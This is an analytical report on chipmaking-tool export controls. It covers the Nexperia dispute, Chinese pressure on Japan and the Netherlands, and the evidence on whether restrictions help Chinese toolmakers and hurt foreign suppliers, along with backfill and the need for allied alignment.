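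On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also allowed the officials it had appointed to look for outside investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that these officials want Wingtech to keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company. A minority stake would help Nexperia if the suspended Affiliates Rule returned, because Wingtech's share would fall below the rule's 50% threshold.

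The two halves of Nexperia are becoming less dependent on each other. The Chinese half has found other sources of wafers, while the rest of the company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has been one of the biggest losers. Its revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Car chips were still scarce that November. Another cause by then was that suppliers were moving capacity to AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

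The dispute is the best available evidence of how quickly China can hurt an ally's industry, though it was over some of the cheapest parts that chipmakers sell, not chipmaking tools.

### Threats and restrictions against Japan

The Chinese threat to Japan most clearly linked to chipmaking tools came in 2024, when the United States was pressing Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of more machines. In September, Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation. It also reported that Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals that carmakers need. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials had mentioned minerals or Toyota was guessing how China would retaliate.

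China does not seem to have carried out the threat, and the threat did not stop Japan from proposing new controls on chip-related technology in January 2025. It may have made Japan more cautious about how far to go. Tokyo had argued for the exemption that Japanese exports received in the American rules of December 2024, but it had commercial reasons to do so regardless of the threat.

The restrictions China did impose on Japan came later, after a quarrel over Taiwan. In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, implied that Japan could intervene if China used military force against the island. On 6 January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and to any other buyer that would help strengthen it. According to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026), China did not specify which goods the ban covered, but experts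 thought it could affect rare earths. Japan's government protested that China had singled Japan out.

China added named organisations to its export restrictions in February and again on 29 June. In June, according to *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026), the ministry put 20 organisations on a control list, including military research centres, and another 20 on a watch list, including a drone company and a shipbuilding and machinery group. Chinese companies may not sell dual-use goods to organisations on the control list. They may still sell to those on the watch list, but the ministry examines those applications more closely.

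By July, Chinese trade data showed that exports of various rare earths and rare metals to Japan had stalled. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* says these were mainly materials related to the defence industry. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States for help with a possible yttrium shortage.

Taiwan was very probably the main cause of the restrictions. They began within two months of Takaichi's remark, and no major new Japanese rule on chipmaking tools came just before them. China's stated aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its alleged nuclear ambitions, as a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). None of the organisations that Liu and colleagues name is a chip toolmaker.

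There are two reasons to suspect some connection with chips. On 7 January, the day after the first restrictions, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films. Toolmakers use yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma, so a shortage could affect Tokyo Electron. Neither is strong evidence of a dispute over tools, because a duty on dichlorosilane would mostly help Chinese chemical companies, and yttrium also has important uses in jet engines.

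China imposed these restrictions for a reason other than Japan's policy on chipmaking tools, so Japan could not expect to end them by selling China more machines. The restrictions may even have weakened China's influence over that policy, because China can't threaten to withhold minerals that Japan is already losing. China could still threaten supplies it has not restricted, especially those that Japan's car industry needs.

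### Why South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have fared better

China has taken few measures against South Korea or Taiwan that directly affect chips. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. But it kept buying Korean memory chips, which it still needs. Huawei relied on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory that came mostly from Samsung.

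In April 2025, the Korea Economic Daily reported that China had told South Korean manufacturers not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. If the report is correct, China was trying to control goods made abroad six months before it issued formal rules for doing so. The warning concerned Korean companies' sales to the United States, not South Korea's chip policy.

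In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply them. On 9 July China banned dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese organisations. The ban seems more likely to have been a response to Taiwan's largest annual military exercise, which began the same day, or to the wider dispute over Taiwan's status, than retaliation for the listing. The eight organisations were mainly in aerospace and defence. Punishing TSMC would have hurt the many Chinese companies that still buy its less restricted chips.

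### Whether the pressure changed allied policy

No allied government is publicly known to have lifted a restriction on chipmaking tools because of Chinese pressure. In March 2023, China's ambassador in The Hague warned that the planned Dutch licensing requirement for lithography machines would have consequences. The Dutch government went ahead that June anyway, then widened its licensing in 2024 and extended it to more measurement tools in 2025.

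It is much harder to tell whether Chinese pressure delayed or prevented any restrictions. Governments rarely announce rules they decide not to adopt, and the Netherlands and Japan would have resisted some American requests anyway to protect their companies' sales. Toyota's reported warning shows one way the pressure could work. A large exporter that makes no chipmaking tools may lobby against controls on them because it expects China to retaliate against it.

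Chip shortages have also affected EU sanctions policy. In April 2026 the EU sanctioned Yangzhou Yangjie, a Chinese supplier of car chips, after investigators found its products in Russian drones and glide bombs. The European Commission then proposed suspending the sanctions for nine months to avoid worsening the shortage left by the Nexperia dispute. Gore-Langton reports that the company lobbied the Dutch trade minister for support. This is fairly good evidence that dependence on Chinese chips can lead Europe to reconsider a security measure, even without a new Chinese ban.

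Opinion has hardened in some respects. Karremans later told the Guardian that he would make the same decision on Nexperia again, and called the affair a wake-up call for the West. In Japan, Takaichi's party won a large majority in February 2026, a month after the first restrictions, although voters had many other reasons to support it. Yet the next Dutch government, which took office that same month, has tried hard to improve relations with China. Both reactions make sense, because a government that has just discovered how dependent it is may want calmer relations until it can find new suppliers.

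### China's approach to The Hague

China's policy towards the Netherlands in 2026 has relied more on offers than on threats. In July the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, led the first Dutch ministerial trade mission to China since 2018. China had sanctioned him in 2021, when, as a member of parliament, he described its treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide. ASML sent representatives, and the two sides signed a letter of intent to create a business council. Only 17 companies made the trip, compared with 165 in 2018. According to China's commerce ministry, the two governments also agreed that month to help Nexperia and Wingtech settle their dispute through consultation (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

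The MATCH Act has given China an opportunity, because the bill would have the United States override Dutch export policy. On 5 November Chinese and Dutch officials met for the ninth round of their regular export control talks. Twenty days later the foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Tom Berendsen, met in Beijing. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) records their support for further contact on semiconductor technology and reaffirms the importance of the export control talks.

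The declaration does not commit the Netherlands to change any licence requirement. During the visit, Berendsen said his country would always make its own decisions on export controls (Zhang, 2026, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*). He was responding to the American bill, but the principle also gives China no say in those decisions.

Chinese state media have made heavy use of the dispute. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and presents it as proof that Washington disregards its allies' sovereignty. In Zhang's report, Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University says that security used to shape Dutch policy on chips but economic cooperation now has priority. These articles indicate what Beijing would like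 the Dutch to do, but they are poor evidence of why Dutch ministers oppose the bill, since protecting ASML's sales and their own authority over exports was reason enough.

In April, China's commerce ministry said it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The same month, the State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory. The regulations give China another way to penalise ASML for obeying American law, though using them that way would undo much of China's diplomacy in The Hague.

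### Allied defences

Japan has the longest experience of defending itself against this kind of pressure. In 2010 China disrupted rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat captain Japan had detained. Japan then financed Lynas, an Australian producer, and encouraged companies to recycle, hold stocks and use less. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to around 60% over the following decade or so, but the rarer "heavy" elements still come overwhelmingly from China. These include yttrium, the subject of shortage fears in 2026.

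Stocks work best against short interruptions. Each transistor costs little, so Nexperia's customers could have stored a year's supply fairly cheaply, but carmakers have to predict which of a car's many different parts will run short. Qualifying a second supplier protects against longer disruptions but takes more time, since carmakers have to test each new part for safety. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets a target for 2030 that no single outside country supply more than 65% of the EU's consumption of any strategic material. Companies have to find and pay for much of the alternative supply themselves.

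Governments have also promised to help each other. In 2023 the G7 countries created a platform to share information about economic coercion and coordinate responses. In October 2025 the United States and Japan agreed to cooperate on mineral supplies, including in emergencies. Neither arrangement guarantees compensation to a country that loses trade because it joined a chip restriction. Japan's reported request for American help over yttrium came a year after the US-Japan agreement, which suggests that the agreement had not solved the problem.

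The EU's strongest legal defence is its anti-coercion instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to change a policy of the EU or a member state. The procedure has several stages:

1. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide by qualified majority whether the conduct amounts to coercion, normally within eight weeks.
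3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to it.
4. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict trade or investment, or exclude companies from public contracts.

Because a response needs a qualified majority, no single government can block it, and the Netherlands cannot trigger one alone. China could argue that its export controls protect national security and are not meant to change European policy, and the Commission would then have to show otherwise.

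The greater weakness of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is probably its slowness. Its first two stages can take about six months, whereas China's full ban on Nexperia's exports lasted about four weeks and stopped car production within that time. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to consider using the instrument against China in October 2025, during the dispute over rare earths, but the EU did not activate it. The instrument could still deter a long embargo, because China sells far more to the EU than it buys from it. Stockpiled parts would protect a manufacturer better against a short one.

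## Whether restrictions strengthen Chinese toolmakers and weaken foreign ones

China can also respond through substitution, which means replacing restricted foreign products with domestic ones. Some critics argue that this makes the restrictions on chipmaking tools defeat themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Chinese chipmakers that can no longer rely on foreign tools buy Chinese ones.
2. The extra sales help Chinese toolmakers improve.
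3. Foreign toolmakers lose income that would have paid for research.
4. China eventually stops needing the foreign tools, so withholding them achieves nothing.

The evidence supports the first two steps fairly well for etching and deposition tools. There is little evidence so far for the third step, and the fourth is not yet true of lithography.

CSIS has published work on both sides of this debate. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that Washington's unusually broad controls have led Chinese fabs to "design out" American tools in favour of Chinese, Japanese and European ones. *Balancing the Ledger* adds that American firms may lose the revenue they need to develop next-generation technology. But the CSIS study of allied export controls, which supplied much of the sales data on stockpiling, rejects the idea that American policy is the main cause of China's efforts.

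### What China would have done anyway

Critics of the first step usually object that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the United States restricted them. According to CSIS, a 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A more detailed roadmap in September 2015, more than two years before the ZTE case, set targets for particular kinds of tools.

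| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply half the tools for 90–32 nm chips | Before 2020 | Very probably missed |
| Chinese firms supply half the 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 | Very probably missed |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips | Before 2025 | Very probably missed |
| China makes immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | First five delivered in 2026 |
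| China makes EUV machines | Before 2030 | Prototype only |

The government also funded this effort before the main restrictions existed. AMEC, a leading maker of etching tools, received an investment from the state chip fund in 2015. Naura, which makes several kinds of tool, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

China has also come to dominate industries in which the United States imposed no restrictions. It now makes most of the world's solar cells and most of the machines that produce them. CSIS thinks China's slower progress in chipmaking tools is better explained by their complexity than by export controls.

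CSIS argues that open sales would not change China's aims, and uses nuclear submarines as a hypothetical example. If the United States sold them to China without limit, China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the state is the only buyer of submarines and can ignore cost, while chipmakers have to compete for customers. A chipmaker that can freely buy a better American machine has good reason not to buy the Chinese one, whatever the government would prefer.

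In 2019 Yangtze Memory, one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain because it expected American restrictions. No significant ones applied to it at the time, but it had seen what happened to ZTE and others. More than 800 people worked on the campaign full time, some of them at the company's suppliers, and it formed major new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

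This supports the first step of the critics' argument, since American policy clearly gave a large Chinese buyer a new reason to choose domestic tools. But if the fear of future restrictions was enough to start the programme, the critics' usual remedy of lifting the present ones would probably not end it, because a later president could bring them back. CSIS concludes that no change in American or allied policy would persuade China to stop.

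### Whether new customers make better tools

A toolmaker probably gains more from learning how its machines perform on customers' production lines than from the sales revenue. Suppose a Chinese etching machine ruins 3% of wafers and its American competitor ruins 1%. A fab that can buy either will choose the American machine, and the Chinese company never finds out what causes the extra failures. If restrictions force the fab to use the Chinese machine, its engineers report each fault and the company can fix it. The fab also tunes hundreds of production steps to the machines it has, so it may not switch back even if the American machine becomes available again.

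Restrictions also hurt Chinese toolmakers in some ways. Until October 2022, they could generally buy critical components from American suppliers and hire American experts, but later rules cut off much of that help. The rules also ended American toolmakers' work for advanced Chinese fabs, which had sometimes included joint research on new production processes.

Research spending suggests that the two effects roughly offset each other. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the restrictions began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 rules had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. The figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and the lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which are among the companies that restrictions were most likely to spur.

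Studies have reached different conclusions about how US restrictions affect the companies they directly target. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones and found that a listing causes significant declines in revenue, employment and assets. *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, cites research that found controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

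Both findings could be right, since a company can shrink while its remaining research becomes more original. Neither study settles the question for toolmakers, which usually benefit when Washington lists their customers but suffer when it lists them.

### How much of the market Chinese companies have

According to CSIS, Chinese companies supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking tools by value in 2023 and 9.6% of those bought in China. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put their share of the Chinese market at 15%. Almost all of these tools were for making older kinds of chips.

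More recent estimates are considerably higher. The figures quoted earlier from the Chinese research firm Jiwei are for 2025. According to the *Electronic Times*, Chinese tools accounted for 23% of what fabs spent on new tools that year and 35% of the machines in their factories, up from 25% of machines a year earlier. For comparison, about 20% of the machines in South Korean fabs are Korean.

The two measures differ partly because Chinese toolmakers mostly sell cheaper kinds of machine. A fab might buy one immersion lithography machine from ASML for $60 million and ten Chinese cleaning tools for $3 million each. Chinese companies would supply ten of the eleven machines but receive a third of the money.

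The installed share seems to rise too fast to be a share of all the machines in the fabs. If an industry with 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, added 20 in a year, it would need 42 Chinese machines out of 120 to reach 35%, so 17 of the 20 new ones would have to be Chinese. If those 17 accounted for only 23% of spending, the average foreign machine would cost about 19 times as much as the average Chinese one. Jiwei may instead be counting only machines installed during the year, in which case foreign ones would cost a more plausible 1.8 times as much.

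The spending share is therefore the safer figure to compare with 2023. It rose by about half in two years if Bernstein's starting figure of 15% is correct, and more than doubled if CSIS's 9.6% is. In a market of $40 billion a year, an increase from 15% to 23% would move $3.2 billion of annual sales from foreign to Chinese companies.

This faster growth came after the strictest rules, as the critics would expect. But Chinese toolmakers had already been growing quickly from a small base for years, and a worldwide shortage of tools also helped them in 2025 and 2026.

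### Etching, deposition and other tools

Chinese companies have made the most progress in tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes record orders for these tools and for electroplating machines, which deposit the copper wiring on a chip. Demand comes from makers of advanced memory and processors and from packaging plants, so Chinese toolmakers no longer sell only to factories that make simple chips.

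James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese companies now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. KLA mainly makes measurement tools, so a comparison with Lam Research or Applied Materials would be more informative. Still, American companies have the most to lose in etching and deposition, and a restriction that other countries do not match is least likely to last there.

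Measurement tools are harder for Chinese companies to make, and their share of that market is small. These tools don't directly earn a fab revenue, but a fab that cannot find its own errors loses more wafers and has more trouble telling whether a new Chinese etching machine is working properly.

The main objection to the fourth step of the self-defeat argument is that a fab needs every kind of tool, so progress in one kind does not make up for a gap in another. Even if Chinese companies supplied every etching and deposition machine in an advanced fab, the fab could not make chips without lithography. A restriction therefore remains largely effective as long as one essential machine has no adequate substitute.

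### Immersion lithography

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology had begun producing China's first immersion DUV machines by July 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The state-owned company was founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital and has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong.

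Aishengna delivered the first five that month, and fabs began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Such a machine can print 28-nanometre chips with a single exposure per layer. With multi-patterning it could in principle reach 7 nanometres, but only if its alignment is far more accurate.

Huawei seems to organise the wider effort. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei finances lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describes its role as "project management". A fab has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven machine, but Huawei, as a major customer, can persuade it to.

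The same report says that the leading machine, which Yuliangsheng helped develop, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that is true, the lenses must have reached China by some other route, and the Chinese company can't count on getting enough of them for large-scale production.

SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This percentage is not very informative, because an easily replaced part counts the same as a lens that perhaps two or three companies in the world can make. Chinese suppliers are also weak in photoresist, with under 1% of the market for the kind used in immersion lithography, according to James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first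 domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

Forecasts of when China will have a real replacement for ASML's machines range from 2028 to 2038:

| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS analysts, 2026 | Immersion machines in high volume | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Immersion machines on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| James, July 2026 | A viable machine for 7 nm chips | 2038 |

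ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) seems premature in treating Aishengna's first machines as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The project's forecast was about commercial scale, and Aishengna's five machines are still in testing. JP Morgan analysts made a similar point to reassure ASML's shareholders, saying that a fab needs a machine that stays fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of production runs.

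Aishengna's plan would still matter if it succeeded. The 20 machines planned for 2027 would equal only 12% of ASML's planned immersion output that year, but they would all go to Chinese fabs. If China normally buys 40% of ASML's immersion machines, as the earlier estimate of a stockpiling rush assumed, it would buy about 52 a year at the 2026 level of output. Twenty machines working half as fast as ASML's would then replace about a fifth of a year's purchases.

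### EUV lithography

The gap is much wider in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine, but it was years from production. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei is trying to compensate with designs that shorten the wiring between parts of a chip. This could make its chips faster without smaller transistors, but competitors with EUV can shorten their wiring too.

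The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first EUV machines for high-volume production had sources of about 250 watts and could process around 125 wafers an hour. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a similar machine with a 15-watt source would probably process only about ten. A fab could not make money at that speed. The light source is also only one part of the machine, and the mirrors may be just as hard to copy.

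Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results to attract more money. Both are good reasons to discount announcements of prototypes, but they apply less to anonymous sources' reports of work that China was trying to keep secret.

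### What foreign suppliers have lost

The best evidence on suppliers comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024). They took the Chinese organisations added to three American export control lists and used a database of companies' suppliers and customers to find American companies that were selling to one of them when Washington listed it.

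They first looked at share prices. For each of 156 suppliers, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the wider market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern after a listing. On average, the shares lost an extra 2.5%, or $857 million per company. Multiplying that loss by the number of suppliers gives the $130 billion figure that critics of export controls often cite.

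They then compared affected suppliers with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Outcome | Effect on affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

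These figures compare affected suppliers with similar companies, so an affected supplier's revenue could still have grown, but more slowly. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that Washington had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on. They did not make up the loss by finding new customers in the United States or allied countries.

The Chinese companies adjusted better. They replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at the non-American companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied to the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more to restricted Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government stepped in. So at least some of the sales American suppliers lost went to companies in other countries,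 and that shift did not keep technology from China.

The paper supports the claim that restrictions make suppliers lose money, but they are self-defeating only if suppliers' research also suffers. The paper's main results do not cover research spending, and stable capital investment suggests that companies protected their long-term plans. The paper also covers many industries, and the period it studies is almost entirely before the October 2022 rules.

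CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. It uses their statements to investors to decide which ones a restriction had affected, then compares research spending in the two years before and after the restriction.

| Restriction | Rise in research spending at affected companies | At other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
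| Chip and tool rules, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and by 12% at the others. Patents take 18 months to appear, so the study has no patent figures for the 2022 rules.

The evidence does not show that restrictions increase research, because the 2022 rules hit companies that make AI chips and the tools to produce them just before their business boomed. Nvidia is the obvious example. CSIS offers the boom as one explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' strong market positions. The index is also from September 2024, so the sample leaves out any company that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

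The study shows that these companies spent much more on research despite losing Chinese sales, but not how much they would have spent without the restrictions. The evidence on larger losses of sales is mostly theoretical. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that often argues for the technology industry's interests, uses an economic model to estimate the effect of cutting American chipmakers off from China's commercial market. It finds that their revenue would fall and that research spending could fall too. That scenario goes well beyond the present rules, and the model concerns chipmakers more than toolmakers.

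### The tool shortage of 2026

The AI boom means that losing Chinese sales would hurt toolmakers much less than before. ASML described its orders in the first half of 2026 as "extremely strong". If it stopped selling a machine to a Chinese fab today, another customer would probably buy it.

Losing sales in China would reduce ASML's research budget less if other customers replaced some of those sales. ASML forecast research spending of about €1.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, roughly a tenth of its forecast sales of €11–12 billion. Its sales in China should come to about €9 billion for the year. If it lost all of them and cut research in proportion, the cut would be roughly €0.9 billion a year. If other customers replaced two-thirds of those sales, it would be about €0.3 billion. ASML might not cut research at all, since its lead over competitors depends on that spending.

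Losing Chinese customers would hurt foreign toolmakers more in a slump. In 2023, when memory makers elsewhere were delaying deliveries, Chinese customers took many of the machines. Toolmakers now building extra factories will have more capacity to fill when the boom ends, and they may then badly need Chinese orders.

The shortage of chipmaking tools has been an opportunity for Chinese toolmakers. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* reports that new foreign tools now take more than a year to arrive. Chinese fabs used to get around such delays by buying second-hand machines, but those are scarce too. Samsung and SK Hynix are keeping old machines they would once have sold, and buyers in India and Vietnam want the rest. Foreign toolmakers can't quickly increase production, partly because they are competing with data centres for the chips used in their tools.

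Chinese toolmakers can often deliver sooner than foreign ones. According to figures from JW Insights (Jiwei) cited in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026), some foreign deliveries take 24 months. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by between 13.8% and 69% at most of China's eight main toolmakers, according to 이. Profits at some etching and deposition companies more than quadrupled, though others lost money because of heavy research spending. Chinese toolmakers also have trouble getting components, which may delay some deliveries.

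A Chinese fab that cannot wait two years for an American etching machine has a reason to buy a Chinese one, even if the American machine is legal to buy. The shortage explains some of the recent growth that critics attribute to restrictions, although nobody seems to have measured how much. Because of the shortage, restrictions also cost foreign companies unusually little, while Chinese fabs are replacing foreign machines unusually fast. By the time deliveries speed up, some of the customers that foreign toolmakers are losing now will have tuned their production to Chinese machines.

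### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

An earlier dispute between two American allies is a useful comparison. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed: high-purity hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; certain photoresists; and a plastic film called fluorinated polyimide. Japan cited security grounds. It continued to approve many shipments, and Korean chip production never stopped.

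Korean companies looked for other suppliers anyway, and their government paid for research and helped speed up testing. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, as Korean firms such as Soulbrain expanded production and Samsung and SK Hynix approved their products. Japanese producers lost much of their Korean business. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japan still supplied roughly three-quarters of South Korea's imports in 2022. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but Korean buyers did not simply go back to their old suppliers.

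This matches the Chinese experience in two ways. The buyers reacted more to the risk of losing supplies than to any actual shortage, as Yangtze Memory did in 2019. They also replaced the simpler product quickly but remained dependent on the harder one, much as China has done better in etching than in lithography.

But South Korea had an easier task. A chemical is simpler to copy than a lithography machine, and the Korean companies that made the substitutes worked closely with two of the world's best chipmakers. Japan was also acting alone, so Korean fabs could buy photoresist from a plant in Belgium partly owned by a Japanese company, and the American company DuPont agreed to make some in South Korea. Chinese chipmakers likewise bought from ASML and Tokyo Electron when only the United States restricted tools.

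## Why restrictions on tools depend on allies, and what alignment requires

South Korea's chipmakers coped with Japan's restrictions partly because companies in other countries could sell them photoresist. This is backfill, in which a foreign supplier makes a sale that a restricted supplier had to give up. American officials worry about backfill in chipmaking tools too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, complained to Congress about countries "backfilling" and threatened to act alone if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not cooperate, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

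### How backfill works

Suppose a Chinese fab plans to buy ten etching machines at $5 million each, six from an American company and four from a Japanese one. The United States bans the sale, and the Japanese company supplies all ten. The American company loses $30 million in sales, the Japanese company gains $30 million, and the fab gets every machine it wanted. If the Japanese machines are a tenth slower, the fab needs seven of them to replace the six American ones (6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7), so the ban costs it $5 million for one extra machine.

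A shortage of tools only partly prevents backfill. A Japanese company with no spare capacity can divert six machines from a customer in Taiwan to China, and the Taiwanese customer can then buy the six American machines that China was not allowed to buy.

A company can even backfill its own restricted sales from factories abroad. In 2020 an analyst asked KLA's chief executive how a new American rule would affect sales to China. According to CSIS, he replied that it would affect the tools KLA made in California. KLA also had large factories in Israel and Singapore.

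Backfill is impossible when nobody else makes the tool. Imagine a production line that needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, etching machines from the United States and coating machines from Japan, with no other source for any of them. If one machine of each kind can process 1,000 wafers a month, then

monthly output = 1,000 × the smallest of the three numbers of machines

A fab can't make chips without lithography machines, however many etching and coating machines it has. Any of the three countries can stop production without the others' help. But each has a reason to let another country act, because the one that acts gives up sales for everyone's benefit. After the Netherlands withheld EUV machines in 2019, American companies kept selling most types of their tools to Chinese fabs until October 2022.

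The real industry lies between these two cases. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* counts 11 types of advanced tool in the October 2022 rules for which American technology had no foreign substitute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the international nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. With so few suppliers, a handful of governments can restrict a tool completely. But if a tool has even two suppliers, one can fill the orders that the other is barred from taking. Nikon, for example, also makes immersion lithography machines, so a Dutch ban on them works only if Japan bans them too.

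An American monopoly may not last either. Bown (2023) warned in *The Return of Export Controls* that Dutch and Japanese firms could take over the market American companies had left. A company that does not make a tool today may develop one if Chinese fabs promise enough orders.

### The parts of alignment

Alignment means more than having the same list of restricted machines. Supplier countries can differ in at least seven ways.

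| Part | Example of a gap | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Items | One country lists a machine and another does not | Buy it from the country that does not |
| Buyers | One country names a fab and another restricts only certain machines | Buy unlisted machines for the named fab |
| Servicing | One country stops repairs and another allows them | Keep the serviced machines running and buy more of them |
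| Components | One country withholds parts from Chinese toolmakers | Build Chinese tools with another country's parts |
| Licensing policy | One country refuses most applications and another approves most | Apply where approval is likely |
| Enforcement | One country inspects shipments and another trusts the paperwork | Order through a seller willing to misdescribe the goods |
| Timing | One country's rule starts months later | Stockpile in between |

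Two countries can restrict the same tools but let very different numbers of them reach China. Suppose each receives applications to export 100 machines of the same type in a year. The first country presumes denial and approves 5. The second decides case by case and approves 70, and its small inspection staff misses another 10 that sellers pass off as an unrestricted model. Chinese fabs get 5 machines from the first country and 80 from the second.

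Outsiders can easily overestimate alignment because governments publish their lists but usually keep licensing decisions confidential. In this example, comparing the lists would reveal none of the difference.

Some gaps reflect differences in law. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) finds that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. But they can generally restrict advanced chips and tools that no international agreement covers, so CSIS concludes that a lack of legal power alone cannot explain the gaps. Allied governments have also chosen not to use some of the powers they have.

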